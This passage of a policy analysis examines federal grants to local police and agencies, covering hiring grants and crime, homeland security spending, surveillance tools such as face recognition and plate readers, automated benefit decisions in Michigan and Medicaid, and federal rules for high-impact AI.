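Other studies of the program support the same conclusion. Cook and colleagues (2017), whom the COPS Office paid to study the 2009 grants, looked only at cities near the cutoff. Weisburst (2018), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, used grants from many years and accounted for which departments had applied.

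| Study | Effect on police numbers | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Owens | 0.7 officers per funded officer | Fewer robberies, assaults, burglaries and car thefts |
| Weisburst | About 0.65 officers per funded officer | 13% less violent crime for every 10% more police |
| Cook and colleagues | Up 2.1% | Violent crime down 9.2%, property crime down 3.6% |
| Mello | Up 3.2% | Cost of crime down 3.5% |

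Cook and colleagues' estimate for violent crime is imprecise and implausibly large for such a small increase in police. The other estimates are close enough to one another to be strong evidence that the grants reduced crime.

Whether the hiring grants were worth the money depends on the assumptions. In a working paper, Mello estimates that 9,450 additional officer-years cost about $1.75 billion, or $185,000 each, and produced benefits of $352,000 each, for a net gain of about $1.6 billion. The COPS Office quotes that total and states that the program easily passes a cost-benefit test, but Mello also found that it fails under more conservative assumptions. The benefit was greatest where unemployment had risen most. There, 1 percent more police cut the cost of crime by about 1.4 percent, twice the effect in the cities that the recession had hurt least. A grant designer could reasonably conclude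 that hiring grants do the most good when local budgets are collapsing.

The $352,000 includes the harm crime does to its victims but not the harm extra policing does to the people police stop and arrest. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) found that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides and that the effect, relative to population, is twice as large for Black victims as for white ones. But larger forces also make more arrests for low-level offenses, which fall disproportionately on Black residents, and the people arrested are often not the people protected.

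Grants for drug enforcement had similarly mixed effects. Cox and Cunningham (2021), in *Financing the War on Drugs*, studied the competitive Byrne grants that Congress created in the 1980s, forerunners of today's Byrne JAG formula grants. The grants increased police hiring, reduced overall crime and raised arrests for selling drugs among both Black and white residents. They also widened the gap between the two groups' arrest rates by about 1 per 1,000 Black residents.

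The gap between Black and white arrest rates can widen even if the white rate grows faster in percentage terms. Suppose police arrest 1 in every 1,000 white residents and 5 in every 1,000 Black residents for selling drugs. If the white rate doubles to 2 and the Black rate rises by 40 percent to 7, the gap grows from 4 to 5 per 1,000. The grant rules didn't mention race, but the grants paid for more of what police were already doing, which included arresting Black residents at much higher rates. Anyone who evaluated the program only by the fall in crime would have judged it a success and missed the wider gap.

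### Why homeland security grants lack this evidence

Researchers could evaluate the hiring grants for three practical reasons:

- The COPS Office kept the scores and released them under a public records request, so Mello could see who had narrowly lost.
- Departments report their number of officers to the FBI every year, so he could check what the money bought.
- Robberies and car thefts happen often enough for a change of a few percent to show up.

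Homeland security grants have none of these advantages. Every state gets money, so there is no state without a grant to use as a comparison. No public list shows what local agencies bought. Terrorist attacks are so rare that a city can go 20 years without one regardless of how good its equipment is.

Even without a count of prevented attacks, DHS could measure whether UASI money improved preparedness by comparing metropolitan areas that narrowly qualified for it with those that narrowly missed it. Useful measures would include how quickly a bomb squad arrives, whether neighboring departments' radios work together, and how teams perform in an unannounced exercise. Outsiders would have to do the scoring, because grantees now assess their own abilities and gaps every year and can use a gap to argue for more money.

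The hiring program could also become harder to study. Amy Solomon, who used to run the Justice Department's main grant office, told NPR that new grants from the department appear to bypass the usual competitive peer review, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ unleashes new ploy to punish Democratic cities*. If department leaders choose the winners directly, researchers will have no cutoff to use.

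### Snow-cone machines and fusion centers

The best-known criticism of homeland security grants came from Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma who campaigned against wasteful spending. His office spent a year on *Safety at Any Price* (2012), a review of UASI, which had paid out $7.1 billion by then. According to the Washington Guardian (2012), the purchases included 13 snow-cone machines in Michigan and a $98,000 underwater robot in Columbus, Ohio. Illinois officials spent millions on a video surveillance system that failed (Government Executive, *Coburn adds snow-cone machines, armored-vehicle pumpkin festival protection to his hit list*, 2012).

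Sen. Tom Coburn picked his examples because they were bad, and 13 snow-cone machines are a trivial part of $7.1 billion. His more serious charge was that DHS could not track how states spent the money and had no adequate measure of what they needed. A DHS spokesman replied that the department "fundamentally disagrees" with his view of the grants' value and defended them as an investment in first responders, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Department of Homeland Security spending questioned as debt looms*. The quoted reply did not include a measure. A year later Coburn's office repeated the charge in *Ten Years Later*, when total spending on homeland security grants had passed $35 billion.

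Critics also pointed out that $8.5 billion in awarded grants was still unspent in January 2012. The delay suggests that many of the needs were less urgent than applicants implied. Privacy SOS's *Another DHS boondoggle* lists the unspent money as waste, but it is weak evidence of that, since recipients have years to spend each award and large purchases take time.

Coburn was also the senior Republican on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published an inquiry into fusion centers in October 2012. States and cities run these offices with federal help to pool intelligence from local police and federal agencies. The subcommittee examined more than a year of reports that DHS staff had sent from the centers. Most of the reports had nothing to do with terrorism, some endangered civil liberties, and none had uncovered an active terrorist plot. DHS could only estimate that it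 had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers.

DHS called the inquiry out of date and said it misunderstood the centers' role. The second objection has some merit, because the centers also pass federal warnings to local police and help with ordinary criminal cases, which a count of reports sent to Washington would miss. But the wide range of the spending estimate is a problem whatever the centers' role, because DHS cannot say whether the program was worth the money without knowing its cost to within a billion dollars.

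### Checking categories instead of results

DHS has since tightened control over how grantees spend the money. In 2020 it began requiring them to spend 20 percent of their State Homeland Security Program and UASI money on national priority areas, such as cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places. It raised the requirement to 30 percent in 2021. The Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the areas, which changed every year from 2020 to 2022.

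GAO's *Homeland Security Grants* (2024) found that DHS had not fully documented its reasons for choosing grant priorities. FEMA officials said that the Secretary sometimes made the decisions verbally and that the officials who took part in the first discussions had left. According to GAO's summary page for the report, DHS later wrote down its reasons for the 2024 priorities and told staff to do the same in future years, and GAO closed its recommendation on documentation as implemented.

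States put 36 percent of their program money into the priority areas in 2020, 52 percent in 2021 and 48 percent in 2022, well above the required minimums. They may have shared the Secretary's priorities, or the categories may be broad enough to cover what they already wanted. Houston's police bomb squad got $720,821 for response vehicles, robot upgrades, portable X-ray equipment and training, and the money counted toward combating domestic violent extremism. The purchase may have been a good one, but the squad would need the same robot whether or not a domestic extremist built the bomb.

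Election security shows what happens when a required spending category does not match grantees' needs. In 2022 it had no spending minimum, and grantees spent almost nothing on it. FEMA officials put the share at 0.002 percent, while GAO's table shows 0.04 percent of state program money and 0.1 percent of UASI money. DHS then required 3 percent in 2023, which would come to roughly $30 million. Eight of the 16 grantees GAO interviewed said they had trouble meeting the requirement, in some cases because they did not need election security or could already get money for it elsewhere. One bought a single security barrier that it could use only for elections.

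Eight of the 16 grantees GAO interviewed said the national priorities competed with regional ones, and some had delayed local projects as a result. *Fiscal Attention (2017)* argues that federal money generally draws police departments away from the services their residents want. GAO chose the grantees to cover different regions and award sizes, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is nationwide.

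FEMA checks compliance mostly by reviewing documents. From fiscal 2020 to 2022 it put 280 of 7,413 projects on hold, mostly because the proposal lacked detail, covered something the grant does not allow or did not fit its category. It did 42 desk reviews and five site visits, with no site visits in the first two years because of the pandemic. Of the 14 corrective actions it issued in fiscal 2020 and 2021, 12 concerned grantees' policies and procedures. These checks can confirm that a city bought a bomb robot and labeled it properly, but not that the robot works or that anyone needed it.

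The gap remained in January 2026, when the Congressional Research Service listed the lack of clear metrics and transparent reporting among the recurring problems with these grants. It also noted that police overtime has become an eligible expense. Overtime makes it easier to replace local spending with grant money, because every city already pays for some and it leaves nothing to inspect. A bill before Congress, the DHS Grants Accountability Act, would set detailed criteria for distributing the money and fix the application dates. Those changes could help grantees plan but would not by themselves measure results.

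### From terrorism to the pumpkin festival

Congress also reserves part of the money for law enforcement terrorism prevention, which includes sharing intelligence, protecting likely targets and intercepting attackers. Grantees had to spend 25 percent on it in 2020 and 35 percent by 2023. Every state must therefore fund police projects, even if it needs hospital beds or evacuation plans more.

The police then have equipment for an event that will probably never happen in their town. Leaving an armored truck in a garage for 15 years looks wasteful, and officers need practice with it, so they start taking it on warrant raids and to public events. The law allows equipment bought to counter terrorism to be used in other emergencies. Keene, New Hampshire, a town of 23,000, used a homeland security grant to buy a BearCat. *Homeland Security grants subsidize dystopia* (Healy, 2012) quotes the police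 chief's defense: "Do I think al Qaeda is going to target Pumpkin Fest? No." The chief added that fringe groups might want to make a statement there.

Everyday use can be good practice for emergencies, as when a bomb squad answers every call about a suspicious package. But it also changes what an evaluator should measure. If police use an armored truck mainly to serve warrants, the relevant evidence is the research on SWAT raids and crime, and the truck's value in a terrorist attack is a small part of the case for it. DHS does not ask recipients to evaluate equipment by how they mainly use it, so an agency can justify buying equipment for one purpose and keep using it for another.

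### Who pays for cheap policing

In *Federal Programs and the Real Cost of Policing* (2015), law professor Rachel Harmon explains why a local government might accept a federal program that harms its own residents. Besides requiring money for salaries and vehicles, policing takes away some people's liberty, privacy and property. Security often justifies these harms, but federal programs do not account for them. Harmon argues that local politics normally does, at least roughly, because residents who are angry about police conduct complain to officials who need their votes.

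Suppose a drug patrol costs $100,000 a year and provides $40,000 worth of safety, while its stops and searches do $30,000 worth of harm to residents. No town would pay for it alone. A grant that covers 75 percent of the cost cuts the town's share to $25,000. A council that hears from angry residents adds the harm to that share, compares the $55,000 total with the $40,000 benefit, and refuses. A police chief who receives the money directly may consider only the $25,000 and accept, even though the patrol costs $130,000 in all, including the harm, for $40,000 worth of safety.

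Harmon argues that federal programs weaken local checks on police in two ways. Some give money directly to police departments, which takes away a mayor's or council's leverage. Others blur responsibility, so residents do not know whom to blame. She explains how harm can go uncounted but does not measure it. *Policing's Information Problem* argues more broadly that the country spends more than $100 billion a year on policing with very little idea of what keeps people safe, and tends to ignore the harm to the people police deal with.

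With traffic grants, the funder's own measurements may have increased the harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) distributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the states, partly for police patrols. Since 2008, states have had to report the number of speeding citations, seat belt citations and drunk driving arrests made on the funded patrols. Heydari (2024), in *The Invisible Driver of Policing*, shows how these counts became targets. Arkansas aimed for three stops per hour on grant-funded patrols, and Madison, South Dakota, required two citations per hour.

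NHTSA also promoted traffic stops as a way to catch criminals and trained police to make more stops. Nashville, an early adopter, made more than 700 stops per 1,000 residents in 2012, about seven times the national average. Police there stopped Black drivers at a rate 61 percent higher than the rate for white drivers that year. A study in Nashville found no relationship between the number of stops and serious crime. In Flint, Michigan, stops under the same program rose from 1,015 in one six-month period to 4,499 in the next, and the evaluation did not assess traffic safety.

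The evidence is mixed. Several studies find that police on the highway reduce crashes, and a careful evaluation in Shawnee, Kansas, found fewer collisions and robberies where police used the program. Heydari's figures on rising stops also mostly lack a comparison group, the same weakness he finds in police departments' claims of success. His most useful example for a grant designer is Fayetteville, North Carolina, where police shifted from stops for minor or unrelated reasons to stops for dangerous driving. Safety improved, and crime did not significantly rise. Counting crashes rather than citations would distinguish the two kinds of stop.

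NHTSA has since ended its funding for the training program, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *How the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Enabled Pretextual Traffic Stops*.

### Protection that crosses town lines

The main reason to subsidize local protection is that much of it benefits people who do not pay local taxes. Suppose a bomb squad costs $1 million a year and is worth $400,000 to the city that runs it and $800,000 to the towns around it. The city would not pay for it alone, although the region gains more than the squad costs. A federal grant of $600,000 would lower the city's cost to what the squad is worth to it. The same reasoning applies to shared intelligence and to cybersecurity, since a breach in one county's network can spread to others. It also supports some national priorities that grantees dislike, because a city on its own would spend too little on threats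 that mostly endanger other places.

The case is clearest for large events. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Secret Service has no process for reimbursing local police who help protect national special security events such as presidential nominating conventions. Some argue that states already receive preparedness grants for this work, while others say the federal government should pay for events that serve the whole country. Harmon and Heydari also do not want the federal government to withdraw. In *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing* (2023), they and Barry Friedman argue that states and localities often lack the capacity and expertise to change policing, and that the federal government should use its power to reduce the harm.

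This defense is stronger when more of the benefits reach other places. Masera's work on surplus equipment also suggests a limit, because if some crime moves next door when one town strengthens its police, the effect on neighbors is partly harmful. A funder that accepted the argument would pay a larger share when more of the benefit goes elsewhere. It might pay the whole cost of guarding a national event and about half the cost of a regional bomb squad, and leave a festival patrol to the town that holds the festival. The Homeland Security Grant Program requires no local contribution for any of them.

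## How surveillance and AI tools have reached state and local agencies with federal help

Federal support has also given local agencies tools that collect and analyze information, such as phone trackers, face recognition and crime forecasts. Like a regional bomb squad, a shared database of suspects can help towns that did not pay for it. The database can also harm people in those towns, because an officer in one county can search records about residents of another.

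### Phone trackers and the FBI's secrecy terms

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone tower, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identification numbers. Police use the signals to locate the phone they want, but the device also picks up other phones in range.

In December 2016 the staff of the House Oversight Committee reported that state and local agencies had spent more than $1.8 million in DHS grants on cell-site simulators, which cost $41,500 to $500,000 each. That sum would buy between about 4 and 43 devices. The ACLU eventually counted 75 agencies that had one, so unless DHS missed some purchases, many of them must have used other money.

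The main rule that came with the devices was secrecy. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio equipment, let the manufacturer sell simulators to local police only if the buyers first coordinated with the FBI. The FBI then had departments sign nondisclosure agreements. Its 2012 agreement with the sheriff of Erie County, New York, barred the sheriff from revealing the device in court without permission and let the FBI ask him to seek dismissal of a case to keep the device secret.

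The FBI argued that criminals could evade cell-site simulators if they knew how the devices worked, but judges cannot rule on searches they do not know about. The Erie County sheriff's office used its simulator 47 times between 2010 and 2014 and apparently sought a court order only once. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used one about 4,300 times since 2007. The next year, a Maryland appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to use one.

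In September 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its agents to get a warrant in most cases before using a cell-site simulator, including when they help local police. The policy did not cover a sheriff using the office's own simulator, even one bought with a federal grant. Secrecy about the devices made them nearly impossible to evaluate, because researchers could not tell from court files which cases had involved one.

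### A grant for one sheriff, a system for 240 agencies

In 2001 the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, began building one of the country's first police face recognition systems with a $3.5 million federal grant. Bill Young, a local congressman who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, arranged the grant. Officers could compare a photograph with mug shots and, later, with driver's license pictures.

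The sheriff gave other agencies access to the system. By 2016, according to researchers at Georgetown University's law school, more than 240 agencies could use it and together ran up to 8,000 searches a month. Officers did not need to suspect someone of a crime before searching, and the sheriff's office did not audit searches for misuse. Federal officials had funded one applicant, and any terms in its grant did little to govern the other agencies.

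A Jacksonville case shows why the missing rules mattered. In 2015 undercover officers bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they could not identify. An analyst ran a phone picture of him through the system and got several candidates. Police arrested one, Willie Allen Lynch, who received an eight-year sentence. Prosecutors never gave his lawyers the other candidates' photographs, and in 2018 a Florida appeals court held that he had no right to them.

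Lynch may well have been the seller, since jurors could compare him with the officers' pictures. But neither the jury nor the public could judge how reliable the search was. Florida police's accounts of crimes they solved with the system leave out the searches that pointed to the wrong person.

### Predictive policing and the missing list

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research arm, gave planning grants to several police departments in 2009, then paid for trials in Shreveport, Louisiana, and in Chicago. It also paid RAND to evaluate both trials.

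In Shreveport, RAND randomly chose which police districts would use the forecasts and found no statistically significant difference in property crime after seven months. In Chicago, police had a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. RAND suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects rather than to offer help.

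The software has done well in one trial, in Los Angeles. Researchers compared its forecasts with those of police analysts on randomly chosen days, and crime fell by about 7 percent when officers patrolled the locations it chose. Some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the software. The city's police also ran a separate program, partly funded by the Justice Department, that listed "chronic offenders." In 2019 the police department's inspector general found that 44 percent of the people listed had one arrest for a violent crime or none. The police department ended the program that year.

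Researchers could learn this much because NIJ had chosen the sites and paid for evaluations. Byrne JAG has no such arrangement. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Yvette Clarke and other members of Congress asked the Justice Department which agencies had bought predictive software with its grants. The department replied that it had not tracked those purchases. Without such records, a funder cannot warn buyers when an evaluation finds that a product does not work. In January 2024 Wyden, Clarke and several other senators asked the department to stop funding the software until it could show that grantees were not using it to discriminate.

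### Face matching for deputized officers

DHS now supplies a face recognition tool directly, so local agencies do not have to buy one. DHS documents and news coverage describe three apps that are easy to confuse.

| App | Users | What the officer sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers | Name, date of birth, immigration file number and any deportation order | In use |
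| Mobile Identify | Local officers working with ICE | Contact ICE, or let the person go | On Google Play from October 30, 2025; gone by December 5 |
| ICE Task Force Module | State and local officers acting for ICE | Do not detain or arrest, or a code for getting more from ICE | Approved September 25, 2025; number of users unknown |

Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, first reported the Task Force Module in June 2026. The fullest account of the 10-page privacy form behind it is Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. A scan works like this:

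1. An officer acting under ICE authority photographs someone's face with a phone.
2. The app attaches the location and sends both to DHS.
3. A CBP system compares the face with more than 250 million records, which include visa photographs and records from airport identity checks.
4. The officer gets a text message not to detain or arrest the person, or a reference code to use with ICE outside the app.
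5. DHS keeps the photograph for 15 years, whether or not it matched.

The officer sees much less than a federal agent using Mobile Fortify, which limits what a curious deputy can learn about a neighbor. But the person photographed is not notified, and ICE acknowledges in its form that the person could be a U.S. citizen. Officers do not know someone's citizenship before a scan, because they scan people to find it out.

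False matches also become more likely as the search grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every billion comparisons. At an airport gate, CBP compares a traveler with photographs of a few hundred expected passengers. With 300 photographs, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 3 million. When the app searches 250 million records for someone on the street who is not in them, the chance is about 22 percent (1 − e^−0.25). The app's real error rate may be better or worse than the assumed one, and CBP could require a closer match or search fewer records. But good results at airports would not show that the app is safe to use on the street.

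#### Who has it

NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reported in June that about 1,300 agencies were in the Task Force Model, which lets their officers make immigration arrests on patrol. The number had passed 2,000 by December. These agencies are potential users of the app, but ICE does not publish how many have it. Ramm found no record that any agency had received the Module and no report of a scan by a local officer. ICE's form lists a launch date of September 24, 2025, one day before the privacy office approved it, but also describes the project as still in development.

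The history of Mobile Identify is just as unclear. CBP released it through Google's app store, and 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* reported it a few days later. 404 Media's *DHS’s Immigrant-Hunting App Removed from Google Play Store* reports that Google said it did not remove the app and referred questions to the developer. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats say the app was available to state and local police until December 2025.

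Mobile Identify and the Task Force Module may be the same product. CBP developed both, both give the officer one of two answers, and the store listing for Mobile Identify carried the title "The 287 TFM app," according to Biometric Update's *CBP expands mobile facial recognition to local police through new app*. "TFM" could stand for Task Force Module or Task Force Model. If the two are the same, Mobile Identify's disappearance from the store may mean only that DHS now distributes it privately. Biometric Update also raises the possibility that the Module is Mobile Fortify. DHS declined to give NPR more detail.

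#### The arguments over it

DHS told NPR that it wants local partners to have the tools they need to support its deportation mission, and that its methods are constitutional and respect privacy. ICE calls the Task Force Model a "force multiplier." The app could also spare some people an arrest, since a deputy who doubts a driver's immigration status could check it at the roadside instead of at a jail.

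Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project asks whether officers need any suspicion before scanning someone or can photograph people on the street at will. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that errors and abuses will grow with the number of users. Nate Wessler of the ACLU argues that DHS is giving a flawed system to police who have no training in making immigration decisions.

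The evidence of error comes from the federal app, Mobile Fortify. Cox reports that it has made mistakes and that agents have used it on American citizens. Ramm describes a 23-year-old citizen in Chicago who said agents handcuffed him and photographed his face before one of them concluded that he had papers. These reports do not give an error rate, but they suggest that a scan can involve being handcuffed, even for someone who has done nothing wrong.

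Oversight has weakened as the 287(g) program has grown. ICE dropped the Task Force Model in 2012 after complaints of racial profiling and revived it in 2025. It has cut officers' training from four weeks to a 40-hour online course, according to Maxwell Commons' *The 287(g) Program*. In January 2025, ICE's acting director suspended the board that had vetted applicants since 2009 and took sole authority to approve them, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues executive order directing DHS to engage states and local officials*. GAO had found in 2021 that ICE lacked clear goals for measuring whether its partners met the program's requirements.

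Local oversight is weaker too. A council that approved an agreement before the Module existed never debated face scanning. In Texas, state law required sheriffs in counties with a jail to sign some form of 287(g) agreement by December 1, 2026, so many sheriffs could not refuse. Hinkle and colleagues counted 429 Texas agencies with agreements by September. ICE also bases part of its payments to agencies on results, which gives them a reason to scan more people.

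The Privacy Act applies to DHS, but the department's privacy office decided that earlier assessments, including the one for airport checks, cover the Module for three years unless the data collected or its use changes. Lawmakers who have investigated Mobile Fortify say it needs its own assessment, and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same objection in a joint letter with other organizations. When DHS listed Mobile Fortify in its public inventory of AI systems, federal agents were already using the app, but the department had not finished the impact assessment, the independent review or an appeal process for people wrongly matched.

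### What the 2026 grant rules allow

Agencies can still use grants to buy their own analytics. DHS lets states spend this year's homeland security money on technology that supports "surveillance, communications, and data analysis" in fusion centers and Homeland Security Task Forces. States and cities must also spend at least 10 percent of their State Homeland Security Program and UASI money, about $98 million in total, on border and immigration enforcement. That can include screening technology or systems for sharing information with ICE.

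For drones, the notice requires grantees to consult FEMA and legal experts, write procedures that respect the First and Fourth Amendments, and train their operators. The passage that allows surveillance and data analysis tools requires none of this. The notice's performance measures include the number of participants, capability gaps closed and arrests, but not whether a tool gives correct answers.

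Another condition requires states to use a federal matching system. FEMA will withhold 20 percent of each award, or about $213 million nationwide, until the state proves that it has met a list of election rules. One rule requires the state to check the citizenship of everyone on its voter rolls within 120 days, using a federal immigration database called SAVE. The body camera program used the same method to make police write policies.

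Byrne JAG is just as open to new technology. Congress has added drones and counter-drone systems to the purposes it can fund, according to the State Justice Institute's *Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program*. Information systems were already eligible. Police1 reports that immigration enforcement is one of this year's four areas of emphasis, and that agencies applying in October 2026 may use their awards for eligible expenses dating back to October 2025. A city could therefore use a grant for software it had already bought.

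Two bills would change these rules in opposite directions. Representative Ann Wagner introduced one in April 2026 that would explicitly let agencies spend JAG and COPS grants on video analytics, rapid DNA machines and software that searches public online material. According to Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, local governments would have to cover storage and maintenance after the grants end. The bill had not advanced since its introduction.

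The other is a moratorium on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. Five Democrats reintroduced it in September 2026. Federal agencies would need explicit authorization from Congress to use such systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). States would have to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Unlike the 2015 equipment lists, this condition would reach tools that police bought with their own money. A state would also lose those grants even if its legislature had good reasons to allow a narrow use, such as identifying a missing child.

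### How a town's cameras end up working for other agencies

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and records the time and place. Police can get an alert when a stolen car goes by or look up where a car has been. By 2012, DHS had awarded more than $50 million in grants for these readers, and cities have also used JAG money and their own budgets.

The more recent growth comes from companies such as Flock Safety, which lease cameras to thousands of agencies and store the records. Departments that share their records nationally can search one another's. Each police chief gains a great deal from joining, but the burden falls on local drivers, because officers who answer to other voters can search the records of their movements.

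This can undo a local rule. Illinois bars police from sharing plate records for immigration enforcement, yet logs that Danville, Illinois, released in 2025 listed more than 4,000 searches for which officers around the country gave an immigration-related reason, some on behalf of federal agents. ICE did not need its own contract, because a cooperating officer could run the search. In another 2025 case, a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her pregnancy, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

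In August 2025 Illinois officials found that Flock had also given CBP direct access to records from the state. The company acknowledged trial programs with federal agencies and paused them. It has since added filters that block some searches, but a filter that depends on the reason an officer types will not stop one who types "investigation." The logs rely on the same typed reasons, so 4,000 is probably an undercount. Still, the logs give researchers far more information than they have for most surplus equipment, because each search leaves a record.

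### Do plate readers and gunshot sensors work?

Researchers have tested plate readers with random assignment, which the 1033 studies did not use. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University picked 30 crime hot spots in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, and sent officers with plate readers to a randomly chosen half. They detected no effect on crime overall or on car theft. The departments had only a few readers, mounted on patrol cars, so the result is weak evidence about cities with hundreds of fixed cameras.

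In Mesa, Arizona, Bruce Taylor, Christopher Koper and Daniel Woods randomly assigned a car theft squad to patrol some roads with plate readers and to check plates by hand on others. With the readers, officers got nearly three times as many matches to stolen cars and recovered about twice as many stolen cars. But car theft did not fall on those roads. The evidence that plate readers help find stolen cars is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent theft, and an agency that promises less crime in a grant application goes beyond the evidence.

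Acoustic gunshot detection, sold mainly under the name ShotSpotter, uses microphones to locate bangs and alert police within about a minute. Cities have bought it with UASI money and other funds. The strongest argument for it is that most people who hear gunfire don't call 911.

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9 percent. Some of the others may also have been real gunfire, because a gunman may leave no shell casing and officers did not record every outcome. The company puts its accuracy at 97 percent, but that figure depends on police reporting its mistakes, and an officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether there was a shot.

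Eric Piza and colleagues used NIJ funding to study gunshot sensors in Kansas City, Missouri. They compared the area with sensors to a combination of blocks elsewhere in the city, weighted so that the two matched before the sensors were installed. Police collected more shell casings and recovered more guns in the sensor area, but shootings did not fall. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues also found that the sensors had no effect on gun homicides across 68 large counties from 1999 to 2016. County totals could hide an effect in the few neighborhoods with sensors, so the county study is more useful alongside the Kansas City results than alone.

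The alerts also take officers away from other work. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after Chicago districts adopted the system, police took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive. Arrests on those calls became about 9 percent less likely. Chicago ended its contract in September 2024. The delays would be smaller in a department with spare officers, so the same sensors could be worthwhile in one city and harmful in another.

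### Automated decisions in benefit agencies

Federal money pays for far more automation in welfare offices than in police stations. The federal government covers 90 percent of the cost of designing and building an approved Medicaid eligibility system and 75 percent of the cost of running it. Federal grants also pay nearly all the administrative costs of state unemployment insurance.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its old system with MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. The software compared what claimants and employers reported, and sent questionnaires to people whose records conflicted. Many never saw them, because the agency posted them to online accounts that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. The software treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages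 and tax refunds to collect it.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but the cases in the two groups differed, so the gap may partly reflect which ones reached a person. Staff still made 9,900 false accusations, and rules that only require "a human in the loop" would have allowed all of them.

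Michigan started finding people guilty of fraud from computer matches alone in 2013. The U.S. Labor Department told states in October 2015 that they could not do this, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

Federal officials moved faster on a Medicaid error in 2023. States were rechecking everyone's eligibility after the pandemic, and software in about 30 of them assessed each household as a unit instead of each person. When a parent did not respond, the software also cut off children who were still eligible, since children qualify at higher incomes than their parents. The federal Medicaid agency ordered the states to stop and to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people. It could do so because it pays for the benefits as well as the software, and states depend on that money every month. But states need federal approval before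 they build these systems at the 90 percent matching rate, and that review had not caught the error.

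## Designing federal support for AI in state and local agencies

Federal Medicaid officials had leverage over states' software because they paid the states every month. Programs that equip the police usually lose that leverage once the equipment arrives. A program for AI tools could keep it, because most of these tools need a live connection to their supplier to work. Through the same connection, the supplier can change a tool after delivery, and officers elsewhere can access its records.

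### How an AI system differs from an armored truck

| | Armored truck | AI system on a supplier's servers | Control compared with a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each truck costs about as much as the last | One more user costs the vendor almost nothing | Harder |
| Updates | Does the same job for its whole life | The vendor can change what it does overnight | Harder |
| Vendor | A good mechanic can keep it running | Stops when the subscription ends | Mixed |
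| Databases | Needs none | Often searches records from other places | Harder |
| Logs | Mileage and whatever officers write down | Can record every use | Easier |
| Switching off | Someone has to collect it | Takes minutes from a distance | Easier |

The 1033 program could never give away more mine-resistant trucks than the military had bought. The supply of software isn't limited this way, so a vendor can sign up hundreds of police departments before anyone has finished testing the product in one. Testing can take months, as it did in Shreveport, where RAND's trial of crime forecasts lasted seven months.

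Rules that name specific items, as the 2015 equipment lists did, work less well for software because an update can change what a product does. Suppose a city buys a program that searches video for stolen cars, and the vendor later adds face search. Officers would then have a capability that nobody tested or voted on, under a product name the council had already approved. Rules for AI therefore have to cover the software's functions as well as its name.

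The advantages in the last two rows depend on where the software runs. If a department installs a program on its own computers, the supplier may have no log of its use and no way to shut it off, much as with a rifle the department owns outright. Even a complete log doesn't allow outside oversight unless the contract gives someone outside the department the right to read it.

Federal officials could also abuse the power to switch a tool off. An official who can cut off a police department for misusing face search can also cut it off because the city council passed an immigration ordinance, which is a realistic worry given the immigration terms on body camera grants. A sudden cutoff could also be dangerous if dispatchers relied on the tool to translate emergency calls. Congress could limit both risks by listing the permitted reasons for a cutoff and requiring notice, except when the tool itself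 is endangering people.

### What federal rules require now

Federal agencies already have fairly detailed rules for their own AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued them as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. For these systems an agency must:

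- test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- keep monitoring the system, and reassess it after significant changes;
- train the people who operate it;
- give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

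An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

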